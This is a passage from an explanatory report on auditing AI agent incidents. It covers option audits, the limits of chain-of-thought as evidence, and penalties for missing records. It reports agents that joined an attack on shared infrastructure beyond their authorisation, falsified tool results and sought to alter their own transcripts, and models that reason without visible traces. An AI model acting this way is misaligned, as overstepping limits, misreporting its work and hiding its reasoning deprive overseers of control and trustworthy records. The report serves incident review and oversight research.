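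Organisations can estimate $d$ by giving reviewers old cases with a known milder alternative and counting how often they find it. The estimate will probably be too high, because the test includes only alternatives that somebody has already found and so leaves out the most obscure ones.

In Waghmare and Sufi's Git experiment, the standard undo command failed to restore a merge in progress. They describe the failure as evidence against an unconditional promise of recovery, but "not proof that no alternative recovery procedure exists."

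A reviewer can sometimes rule out a whole class of actions without listing each one. If the archive disk had only 50 GB free all day, and nobody could have cleared more, then every plan that involved storing 210 GB there would have failed. For actions that can't be ruled out this way, the finding should describe the search, for example "We tested 14 candidates and asked the analyst and the IT department for more", so that another reviewer can check it and add to it.

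Engineers could close this gap by restricting an agent to a few registered calls with fixed arguments. A reviewer could then list every option the agent had, but the agent would be much less useful for ordinary office work.

### The agent's reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. A harness can save this text, but it may not show why an agent deleted something. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its decision, or justify the decision after the fact. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two steps, from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning and from that reasoning to its action, and argues that each has its own limits.

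Suppose the office agent wrote that the interview folder looked unused. This shows that the agent had noticed the last-opened date, but not that the date determined its decision. If the text doesn't mention the archive disk, the reviewer can't conclude that the agent never considered it.

If an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention an option, that is also becoming weaker evidence that the agent didn't consider it, because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes.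 OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at this as they get better at predicting text, so the trend will probably continue. Choosing between deleting a folder and moving it is presumably much easier than these maths problems, so an agent could make that choice without writing down the alternative.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training method that substantially restored the value of written reasoning in test models whose reasoning had become less informative. Such training might help reviewers of future incidents miss fewer of an agent's reasons, but they would still be relying on the model's description of those reasons.

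### What 1,300 transcripts could establish

The researchers in the Hugging Face case had about as much written reasoning as a reviewer could hope for. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

These records established the agents' conduct fairly firmly. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers also checked the two records against each other by taking a random sample of 100 messages and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified, but the cases METR found were small,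 obvious tests.

The agents' motives were much less certain. The researchers had an AI model label every reason that appeared in the text of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their task, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
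| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four apparent reasons. The table can't show which of them made it act. When the AI model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR believes these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

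The researchers had no time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned them, also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Such counts can also vary a lot with the criteria used. In a separate analysis, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scoring, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

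The transcripts are better evidence of what the agents knew than of their motives. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Whatever its motive, it understood that Hugging Face was off limits. That is often enough for an option audit, because it shows the agent knew it could stay away from Hugging Face. Motive matters more for preventing a repeat. If most of the agents wanted to understand the scoring, explaining it might help, but that would do little about agents that joined to help others.

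### What to do with an undecidable finding

If the company that operates the office's agent never saved the list of tools, an auditor cannot determine whether archiving was an option. If the audit affects a fine or a contract, someone has to decide how to treat that uncertainty.

One response to a missing record is to count it against the operator, as if the milder option had been open. The strongest reason to do so is that the operator chooses what to record. Suppose missing records never count against anyone, and two operators each have ten incidents in which their agent ignored a milder action. The operator with full records gets ten adverse findings and the operator with no records gets none, so careful record-keeping is a disadvantage. The operator can also usually see the gap in advance. Nian and colleagues note that a scan of an agent's code before deployment could reveal, for example,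 that its email tool has no structured logging.

Waghmare and Sufi already assume the worst about tools that nobody has classified. A wrong assumption made before an action leads only to an unnecessary request for approval, but one made afterwards can lead to someone being blamed for a loss that nobody could have avoided.

The other response is to record no finding when a question can't be decided. The strongest reason is that a missing record is not evidence of whether the agent had the option. An unsaved tool list is missing whether or not it included an archiving tool. An audit that presumed the worst would state as fact something nobody knows, and engineers who relied on it might spend months fixing a fault that never existed. It could also penalise an operator for erasing a log at Diaz's request.

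The better response depends on why the question is undecidable. No operator could have recorded what a salesperson would have done with a live quote, so it would be unfair to count that doubt against anyone. But a tool list is small, normally contains no personal data and is an obvious thing to save. If it is missing, the reviewer should record both that the archiving option is undecidable and that the operator failed to keep a basic record. The operator can then face a penalty for poor record-keeping even though no one can establish what the agent could have done.

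Suppose an adverse finding costs the operator $10,000, and a saved tool list would lead to one in 30% of incidents. An operator deciding in advance whether to save the list expects saving it to cost $3,000 per incident, so a penalty above $3,000 for a missing list removes the advantage of not saving it. An operator that deletes the list after an incident may already know that it would lead to an adverse finding, so the penalty for deletion would have to exceed $10,000, and be higher still if reviewers sometimes miss the deletion.

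Several companies may hold parts of the evidence, and only the company that could have kept a missing record should be held responsible for its absence. In the PocketOS case, Railway controlled the records of its token settings, and PocketOS wrote its own instructions to the agent. If Railway's records were missing, that would not be a reason to rule against PocketOS.
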